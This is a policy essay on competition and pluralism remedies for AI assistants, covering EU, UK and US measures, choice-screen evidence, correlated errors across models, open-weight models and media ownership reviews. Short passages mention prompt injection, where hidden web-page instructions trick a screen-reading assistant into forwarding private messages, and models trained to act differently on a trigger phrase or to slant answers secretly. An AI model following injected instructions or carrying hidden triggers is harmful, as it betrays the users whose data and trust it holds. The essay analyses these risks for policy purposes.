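The first decision concerns Android, which 60 percent of the EU's mobile users have. Google must let rival assistants respond to a voice command, see what is on the screen, take actions in other apps, such as booking a taxi, and run AI models on the phone itself. It must make most of these changes by August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let rivals respond to a voice command. The later deadline may delay competition considerably, because people are less likely to use an assistant that is harder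 to call up.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the decision with the Commission's April draft. The decision kept twelve of the thirteen planned features, but it now lets Google require certification before a rival gets five of them. Those five include access to data from other apps and the ability to operate those apps, which are among the most valuable features to a rival. Google, or a body it approves, will run the certification. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could harm users.

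Some of the criteria are vague, such as the requirement that a rival show it has "adequately hardened" its assistant against key risks. In an earlier, similar case about iPhones, the Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over who benefits from interoperability. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably considers AI agents riskier than the headphones and watches in Apple's case. Google will also publish fewer progress reports than the draft required, so outsiders will find it harder to notice and report delays.

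The second decision makes chatbots with search functions eligible to receive Google's search data. Google must start sharing in January 2027, at a price set by a formula. It must offer, in anonymised form, the same data it uses to improve its own search engine.

A week later the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results. The total in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) includes a second fine, over Google's app store. The Commission is still discussing with Google how the ranking rule should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The rule limits Google's control over what it promotes, but it protects competing businesses, and an AI summary could treat every hotel website fairly and still give a slanted account of an election.

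Google appealed against both July decisions on 29 September. It asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). Such cases can last for years. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of around €4.1 billion in a case that arose from a 2018 Commission decision about Google's terms for installing its apps on Android phones (*Google Android* (2026)).

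### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

An assistant can also lose access it already has. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business interface starting 15 January 2026. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

Meta argued that it had built the interface for companies serving their customers and that chatbots strained it. It also pointed out that people could get rival assistants elsewhere, including from app stores and websites. But many WhatsApp users might never look for another assistant when one is already in the app they use to message their friends.

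Italy's competition authority acted first. In July 2025 it began investigating whether Meta was abusing its position by placing Meta AI in WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend its exclusion of rival chatbots while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own case that December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose a similar temporary order, because rivals might suffer serious and irreparable harm before a final decision. Both authorities used ordinary competition law. The DMA's messaging rule covers messages between people on different services, not access for chatbots.

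In March, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. The size of such a fee matters as much as access. If it were 5 cents per message, a rival would owe Meta €10 a month for a user who received 200 messages, which the provider of a free assistant could hardly afford. Still, the Italian order came before the exclusion took effect, whereas the American court took years to reach its remedies. Temporary orders may therefore be more useful while people are still forming habits.

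### The United Kingdom: ranking and publishers' control

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. The designation allows the CMA to set rules for Google without first proving that Google broke the law. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

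In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI features, and to give businesses an effective way to complain. It also proposed choice screens on Android and in Chrome, and a firmer right for people to move their search data. Publishers would be able to keep their work out of AI Overviews without leaving Google Search.

Giving publishers control over whether AI summaries use their work could help keep newspapers in business, which matters because assistants mostly rework other people's reporting. It could also make the summaries worse. Independent publishers that blocked web crawlers seem to have left state media with a larger share of the news that AI models learn from. If the most careful British newspapers withdrew from Google's AI Overviews, Google might rely more on outlets with an interest in being quoted. A right to withdraw may be most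 useful as a way for publishers to bargain for payment.

### What choice screens changed

From 2010, Microsoft had to show European users of Windows a choice screen for browsers, but an update in 2011 left the screen out for more than a year. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that daily downloads through the screen fell by 63 percent to a low of about 20,000, then rose to about 50,000 after Microsoft restored it. The screen evidently led people to try Firefox, although downloads do not show how many kept using it.

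The best comparison across countries is *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, which studies rules that limited Google's ability to make itself the default search engine on Android. Google's market share fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area but by more than ten points in Russia and Turkey.

The available alternatives probably explain much of the difference. Russians already knew Yandex, a strong local search engine, while most Europeans had no alternative they liked as much as Google. The design of the European screen may also have made it less effective. It appeared only when people set up a new device, and until 2021 Google made rivals bid for places on it, which favoured companies that earned the most per user.

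Russia also shows that more competition does not necessarily mean less control over information. Users who switched from Google to Yandex chose a company that the Russian government could compel more easily. A competition authority would count that switch as a success even if it made censorship easier.

The DMA's browser choice screens have had larger effects on some small companies. Mozilla reported in 2025 that Firefox's daily users on iPhones had grown by 99 percent in Germany and 111 percent in France since the screens arrived. Mozilla has an interest in showing that the rules work, and Firefox's share was so small before the screens that it remains small after doubling. The screens also affect only people's choice of browser, and most browsers still come with Google as the default search engine.

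### Separating habit, default and quality

People might stay with Google because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about switching, or because Google is better. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to separate these reasons in a field experiment with American desktop users.

| What the researchers did | What happened | What it suggests |
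|---|---|---|
| Required Google users to choose a search engine | Bing's market share rose by 1.1 percentage points | The effort of switching keeps few people with Google |
| Paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks | 33 percent of those who accepted wanted to continue | Many people had underestimated Bing |
| Changed the default from Google to Bing | Many users did not switch back | People often stay with a default because they do not think about it |

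The first two results explain why choice screens have often disappointed. People shown a screen have to choose, but they choose based on what they already believe, and most people who have never used Bing will pick Google. Two weeks of using Bing gave people new information and probably also made it more familiar, so the second result combines learning with habit.

The researchers then used a model to estimate that Bing's market share would rise by 15 percentage points if everyone had accurate beliefs and nothing got in the way of switching. This is a large gain, but most users would still choose Google, so they appear to prefer it for its quality and not merely out of habit.

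People who accepted money to try Bing may have been more open to it than those who refused, so the experiment doesn't show that a third of all Google users would stay with Bing after trying it. The experiment also didn't cover phones, where changing a default can be harder. Switching is probably harder, too, for users of assistants that remember them than for users of the search engines that Allcott and colleagues studied.

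Their results suggest that giving people experience of a rival works better than only offering them one. This fits an experiment at two Beijing universities, where free access to foreign news changed little until researchers paid students to read it. Rotating the assistants on a phone for the first few weeks might change habits more than a choice screen would, but regulators have not tested this on assistants.

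### Does shared data make rivals better?

Data sharing can help rivals only if they are held back by a lack of data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues tested this in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* using a small search engine. They kept its algorithm the same and varied how much data from past searches it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. It did worse mainly on rare queries, for which it had little data.

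Allcott and colleagues, however, used Microsoft's own data to estimate that giving Bing access to Google's queries and clicks would have only a limited effect on market shares. The two findings are compatible because Bing already has far more data than a small search engine, and because better results do not attract people who never try them.

Rare queries may matter for political information out of proportion to their number. A search engine with little data can still find the main stories about a presidential election, but it may miss the only article about a corrupt official in a small town. An assistant that relied on it would then have nothing to report about that official.

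### Objections and replies

Google's main objection to data sharing is privacy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, the company's competition director, Oliver Bethell, said that people use search for "their most personal questions", including medical worries. This concern has some basis. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches.

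The Commission replies that its order requires several layers of anonymisation, which it developed with privacy experts, and lets Google check recipients for serious security risks before sharing anything. But stronger anonymisation would make the data less useful to small rivals, because the usual way to protect people is to remove rare searches, which those rivals need most. Authorities could reduce this conflict by letting rivals train their systems on the data inside a secure facility, without taking copies away.

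The security objection concerns assistants that can read a screen and operate other apps. Hidden instructions on a web page could trick such an assistant into forwarding private messages. Google warns that deep access for outside apps would bypass Android's protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google's own assistant, Gemini, faces similar attacks, so the risk justifies testing every assistant, not excluding Google's rivals. An independent body would be a better tester than Google, which gains whenever a rival fails.

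Google also says that forced sharing would discourage rivals from building their own products, according to Particle.news' *Google Appeals U.S. Search Monopoly Ruling, Seeks Stay of Data-Sharing Order*. The American remedies partly address this free-riding objection by lowering the cap on syndication over time and requiring that rivals plan to invest. But if the cap falls too quickly, small companies might lose access before they could replace it.

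Other critics think the remedies are too weak to matter. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that judges in two cases found Google had broken the law but left its competitive advantages in place. The judge in the second case, about advertising technology, also declined to break up the company. The small effect on Google's market share in Europe supports this criticism. But a rival with few users can still be useful if it reports something that others repeat, as Peru's Channel N did.

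A less familiar objection is that these remedies give governments new ways to reward companies. American enforcers help decide which companies qualify for Google's data, and an administration might favour those whose assistants flatter it. In Besley and Prat's terms, this would make it easier to reward a friendly outlet. The technical committee, the states and the judge all make such favouritism harder. Clear, public criteria would also help, and would limit the discretion the EU has given Google over certification.

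### When users cannot see the slant

All these remedies make it easier to leave an assistant, but they only help people who want to leave. People usually switch because an assistant is slow, expensive or unhelpful, and a slanted assistant may be none of these. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, when a chatbot promoted books discreetly, people could identify those books less than 10 percent of the time.

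Suppose a million people use a slanted assistant and 5 percent of them, or 50,000, notice the slant. If leaving is difficult and only a fifth of those 50,000 leave, the assistant loses 10,000 users. If a new law makes leaving easy and four-fifths leave, it loses 40,000. Easier switching protects the 950,000 who didn't notice only if they switch for some other reason, and they might then choose an assistant that is just as slanted.

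Even if users don't notice a slant themselves, others could. Rivals have a commercial reason to look for bias in a leading assistant and publicise it, so remedies that keep more rivals in business would leave more companies looking. If a journalist or a rival exposed a slant, many users could leave within days, before their anger faded, because they could take their history with them and other assistants would have equal access to their phones. A controller who expected this would have more to lose from slanting the assistant, but only if outsiders had a realistic chance of detecting it.

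## Model pluralism and ownership limits: would more models and more owners help?

Switching from a slanted assistant helps a user only if another one has a different controller and gives different answers. Model pluralism means that several such models are available and people actually use them. Some supporters want more companies to compete, while others want governments or volunteers to supply models too. Older laws with a similar purpose limit what one owner can buy in newspapers and television. These measures mostly affect the control step of the threat model, because they divide control among more people.

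### Four proposals with one name

People use "pluralism" for four proposals that leave different people in charge of the answers.

| Proposal | Who could still steer the answers | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Several competing providers | Each provider, for its own users; any supplier whose model several providers use | Rivals that answer differently |
| Open-weight models that anyone can run | The original developer, through training; whoever hosts a copy | Outsiders can test and retrain the model |
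| Publicly funded models | The government, through budgets and appointments | Independent management and published training data, where these exist |
| One model with several viewpoints | The company, which chooses the viewpoints and how to present them | The user's choice among those on offer |

Suppose a government wants AI assistants to play down a hospital scandal. If several companies compete, it has to win over each independent controller, which gets harder as their number grows. It cannot alter a copy of an open-weight model that a journalist has already downloaded. But most people would use a copy hosted by a company, which can add its own instructions or filters.

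In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public model, and published its weights, training data and code. Publishing the training data makes a deliberate slant in it harder to hide, but a government could still replace the managers or cut the budget, as governments have done to public broadcasters. The training data also leaves out websites that have opted out of AI crawling, which probably excludes some independent journalism.

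A single model can describe a range of views or answer from a perspective that the user selects. Both would help someone who wants to hear more than one side of an argument about taxes, but whoever controls the model would keep all of their power and could, for example, leave a hospital scandal out of every perspective.

### Middleware: letting someone else choose

Another proposal would leave platforms in place but let users choose middleware, which is third-party software that filters, labels or ranks a platform's content. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues for a competitive market in such services. A user might pick one that rates the credibility of sources or one that favours local news. The group's best existing example was NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated more than 6,000 news sources. Fukuyama acknowledged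 that the lack of other examples might mean too few people want to pay for middleware. His group considered making platforms share advertising revenue with middleware companies.

Social media offers the best evidence on whether people would use middleware. In 2023 the social network Bluesky began letting anyone build a feed that other users can follow. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 of their creators. About 44 percent of the feeds had no subscribers. The median among the rest was three, and only 121 feeds had more than a thousand. Bluesky does not reveal who views a feed, so the researchers counted likes as subscriptions and may have missed some readers.

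Nearly all the creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed were unpaid hobbyists, and most feeds simply collected posts that contained certain words. Bluesky gave feed creators less detailed data on users' behaviour than it kept for itself, which made it hard for them to match the platform's own ranking. Thousands of people had written the rules for their own feeds, but most of those feeds depended on one service to run them. SkyFeed hosted 85 percent of all custom feeds in 2024, according to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite.

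A field experiment provides better evidence on effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned participants to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One favoured posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and another added articles from 95 news outlets. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but did not measurably improve knowledge of the news.

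The extension worked without the platforms' help, but only on desktop computers. The trial also provides little evidence about demand, because Stray and colleagues chose the rankings. If given the choice, some users might have picked a service that made them angrier.

Platforms can also withdraw the access that middleware needs. Block Party, a tool that filtered harassment on X, shut down indefinitely after X began charging for access to its data, according to ProMarket. *Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) therefore looks for the regulations that would have to be in place first. *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* (Tyler, 2026) reports a debate in which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" that could still build support for larger reforms. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor, objected that middleware puts the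 burden on users, who know far less than the platforms do.

Middleware would have to work differently for assistants. A new service can reorder the thousands of posts in a feed, but an assistant gives one answer, and no filter can restore what that answer left out. An independent service could instead send the same question to several models and show where the answers differ. How useful that would be depends on how often the models make different mistakes.

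### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. If models chose wrong answers at random, two of them would seldom choose the same one.

| Dataset | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if they chose at random |
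|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford test collection | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Leaderboard of the AI platform Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But pairs of models agreed more when they came from the same company, had the same basic design, or were both accurate. So although better models make fewer mistakes, comparing them may catch a smaller share of those mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones, partly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. A fact-checking service that relied on a second model could have the same problem.

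Users cannot always tell which models are related. Two Llama models from Meta, one built on the other's technology, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

Differences in wording are a poor guide too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models with a method based on file compression. Software that compresses text saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together:

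distance = (size of both compressed together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

Suppose two models' answers compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately. If they compress to 210 together, the distance is 110/120, or 0.92. If they compress to 150 together, they share many patterns and the distance is 0.42.

After adjusting for how often each character appeared, Tieman and Markou compared these distances with the models' mistakes on ten other tests. Pairs of models with the most different patterns shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had, by themselves, almost no relation to how many errors they shared. Two assistants can therefore seem to have different opinions and still fail on the same questions.

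The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, but the rest contained many different images. Schaeffer's team also objected that Jiang's team had not asked any people to write metaphors, and had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which would make almost anything look uniform.

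Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity when they used a stricter comparison, but they also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Anyone can easily change a prompt, though one that produces new metaphors may not produce facts the model never learned.

### Where the similarity comes from

Most companies first train their models on much of the same web text, so the models can pick up the same habits even if no company copies another. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace similar outputs to this first stage. In their experiments, later training on examples of good answers could reveal or amplify the similarity but not create it. They think the similarity may result from how language models learn, in which case even different data might not remove all of it.

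Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct cause. It lets a company build a good model cheaply, but the new model can copy the first model's faults. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) found this in models that work with images and text. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models gave stereotyped answers to 10.5 percent of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for standard models. However, the distilled models leaked less private information.

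Distillation could also spread a political slant. If a controller trained its model to avoid a subject, a rival model trained on that model's answers might avoid it too, without the rival's developers knowing why. But the controller could not change the rival's model afterwards. A new system prompt, for example, would affect only the controller's own assistant.

Any assessment of pluralism should therefore distinguish shared mistakes from deliberate manipulation. If all assistants get a pension reform wrong because they were trained on the same poor articles, asking five is little better than asking one. But if one owner secretly makes its assistant praise the reform, the other four will be unaffected, and the change would be easier to spot because the five usually agree.

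### How many voices are five assistants?

A simple formula estimates how much independent information a person gets from several sources. Correlation measures how closely two sources' errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If n sources make errors of similar size and the person gives each equal weight, then

effective number of voices = n² / (sum of the correlations between every source and every source, including itself).

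Suppose three of five assistants run on one parent model and make identical errors, while the other two are independent. Each of the three has a correlation of 1 with itself and with the other two, so together they add 3 × 3 = 9 to the sum of correlations. The independent assistants add 1 each, which brings the sum to 11. The effective number of voices is therefore 25/11, or about 2.3. This is less than the number of separate models, which is three, because the parent model appears three times and so has too much weight. The HHI gives the same effective number if each assistant has a fifth of the users and the users of all three related assistants count toward the parent's controller.

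Unrelated models are not fully independent either. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The next table applies different correlations to the five assistants.

| Three assistants with the same parent | Correlation between unrelated models | Effective number of voices |
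|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 5 |
| Yes | 0 | 2.3 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Yes | 0.77 | 1.1 |

Forecasting is difficult, and models may differ more on other subjects, so the last row is not an estimate for political questions. The formula also applies to averages, but people usually compare answers in words. A person who followed the majority would do even worse than one who averaged the answers, because the three related assistants would always outvote the other two. A comparison service could avoid this by giving each parent model one vote, if it knew which assistants were related.

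### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models could add sources of information that no company can later change, and they are good enough for many people to use. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may understate the gap.

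Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model overtook models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot released the weights in November, but few people can run them because even a compressed copy is about 1.4 terabytes (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most users therefore still depend on a company with enough hardware to run the model.

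Smaller models offer more independence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best closed models within a year. A year's delay matters a lot for difficult programming but less for explaining a budget, especially if the model can search the web. But people who choose an assistant for work may not keep a second one for politics. Adoption of open models is also "brutally concentrated", according to the newsletter Interconnects, so the number of models available overstates the number in use.

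Critics object to relying on these models for several security reasons. China's content rules apply to the companies that train many of them, and a downloaded copy keeps the refusals it was trained to make. A developer could also train a model to behave differently when it encounters a particular phrase, which testers could easily miss. Users who run a copy on their own computers keep private data from the developer, but any hidden behaviour remains. They also depend on the developer for the next version, and a company or government could stop the publication of weights.

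The other concern is misuse. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A company can block such requests on its own service, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. This protects open models from censors, but it also prevents developers from applying safety fixes to copies people have already downloaded. Governments could reduce this conflict by supporting smaller open models that answer questions well but have little ability to find security flaws.

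### Ownership limits and plurality reviews

Limits on media ownership address control more directly than adding models does, because they can stop one person from acquiring too many sources. But most of these limits were written for particular media, which leaves gaps. In a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Andrea Prat observed that US media ownership rules would not prevent Facebook from buying Fox News.

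The US Diversity Index of 2003, which a court rejected for its inconsistencies, counted all media together. It gave each medium a fixed weight, such as 28.8 percent for newspapers and 24.9 percent for radio, and split that weight equally among the medium's local outlets. In a town with two newspapers and five radio stations, an owner with one of each would have scored 14.4 + 4.98 = 19.38 percent. Prat writes that the index treated large and small outlets alike and did not account for whether an outlet's audience had other sources or whether the outlet carried any political news.

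Britain did better in 2017, when Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. Murdoch's News Corp already owned The Times and The Sun. The European Commission approved the deal because it saw no threat to competition, but EU law let Britain review the effect on plurality separately. Sky had about 6 percent of British news consumption and News Corp about 3 percent, so together they would have ranked third, behind the BBC and ITN. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also considered who controlled the BBC and ITN. The BBC has a duty to be impartial, and ITN's three channels make their own editorial decisions. The CMA recommended allowing the purchase only if Fox gave up Sky News, and Fox never completed the deal.

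The figures in that review, which Prat calls attention shares, were closer to what Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, calls shares of reference. Ofcom's *Media plurality and online news* (2022) explains the difference. Suppose Ann gets all her news from one assistant, which she uses once a day, while Ben uses five other sources once a day each. The assistant accounts for one of six uses, so its share of reference is 17 percent. Its attention share is 50 percent, because it has all of Ann's attention and none of Ben's. Ofcom proposed using both measures because attention share shows more clearly who depends on a single source.

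The Stigler Committee, a group of scholars who studied digital platforms, proposed separate competition and plurality reviews for media mergers. A competition authority would examine prices and consumer choice as usual, and a second review would cover plurality if the merged company's share of attention exceeded a threshold. Competition and plurality reviews can reach opposite conclusions, as they did over Sky.

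The European Media Freedom Act requires all EU countries to have rules for reviewing media mergers. Since August 2025, national authorities have had to consider a merger's effects on public opinion and editorial independence, and whether the companies could survive without it. The test also covers online platforms that provide access to media content. An AI assistant that writes its own answers may not count as such a platform, so courts may have to decide.

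### How a review could count an assistant

Suppose a company whose assistant has 4 percent of a country's news attention wants to buy a broadcaster with 7 percent, and any total above 10 percent triggers a review. If the assistant gets all the credit for its answers, the total is 11 percent and the deal is reviewed. If the newspapers it draws on get half the credit, the total is 9 percent and there is no review. Ofcom has met this problem with Apple News, where people who read a BBC article may report using the BBC, Apple News or both.

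Kennedy and Prat's reasoning implies crediting the assistant, which makes more sense when the concern is manipulation. A reviewer worried about newspapers closing would also need to know whose reporting the answers used. Regulators could record both figures, but they would need data from the AI companies, since users often don't know which model wrote an answer or where its facts came from. Regulators would also have to decide which answers count as news, and Ofcom warns that any official definition of news can look like political interference.

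A more serious weakness is that an assistant can become dominant without its owner buying another company. Gaining users through a better product, a default setting or a contract to supply another company's assistant does not trigger a merger review. Writing about citations, Carragher and Carley similarly observe that plurality rules apply to national media owners, while no media regulator oversees the assistants. In 2022, Britain's plurality test applied only to mergers involving broadcasters or printed newspapers.

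A periodic review of every large source, whatever its origin, would close this gap. A company above the threshold might have to publish its standing instructions or let auditors test its answers. Either requirement would be less drastic than breaking the company up. Prat also suggests conflict-of-interest rules, because an owner may use a newspaper to win favours for a larger business. This worry applies strongly to AI companies that want government contracts or lenient regulation.

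Plurality reviews also carry a political risk. In Britain, a minister decides whether to order one. A government could use such powers to block a critic's purchase and allow an ally's, much as Hungary's government allowed pro-government outlets to merge. Prat concedes that even strict ownership limits cannot stop a sufficiently powerful autocrat from capturing the media.

### What pluralism costs

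More assistants could mean more partisan ones. If two assistants each move their users 10 points in opposite directions, average opinion may not change, but the two groups end up 20 points further apart. A controller could not win an election that way, but the public might find it harder to agree on basic facts or to act together against a power grab.

Critics of middleware raised this problem early, and Fukuyama agreed that some services would deliberately spread false stories. He replied that middleware was meant to reduce the large platforms' power, not to create another power that could rid politics of falsehoods. His answer is convincing if the alternative is a single controller whom nobody can check, but less so if it is a few large companies that already compete and face constant scrutiny.

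Accountability also suffers when there are too many sources to watch. On Bluesky, for example, nearly 42,000 people had created feeds. Journalists who find a false answer in a leading assistant know which company to question, and one correction reaches all its users. But auditors would have to test hundreds of modified open models separately, and many of those models would have no company behind them to respond. A slant in one small assistant does less harm, but a political group that ran fifty of them could reach many people before anyone noticed that the same group was behind them all.

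The third cost is money. If training a leading model costs a billion dollars, five independent models cost five billion, while five brands can share one model for little more than a billion. Brands that share a model can still compete on price and features, but they provide almost no protection against whoever controls it. Dividing the market among many companies could also leave each with less revenue, and a struggling company may agree to stay silent in return for a smaller government favour than a profitable one would accept.

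Adding models helps more against deliberate manipulation than against shared mistakes. Each independently controlled model that people actually use is another one that a government or owner would have to influence. The benefit against shared mistakes soon runs out, because at the correlation of 0.77 found for forecasts, three independently controlled assistants are equivalent to about 1.2 with fully independent errors, and ten are equivalent to less than 1.3. A country with money for one public model might therefore gain more by training it on different sources, such as local newspaper archives, than by adding another model trained on the same web pages.
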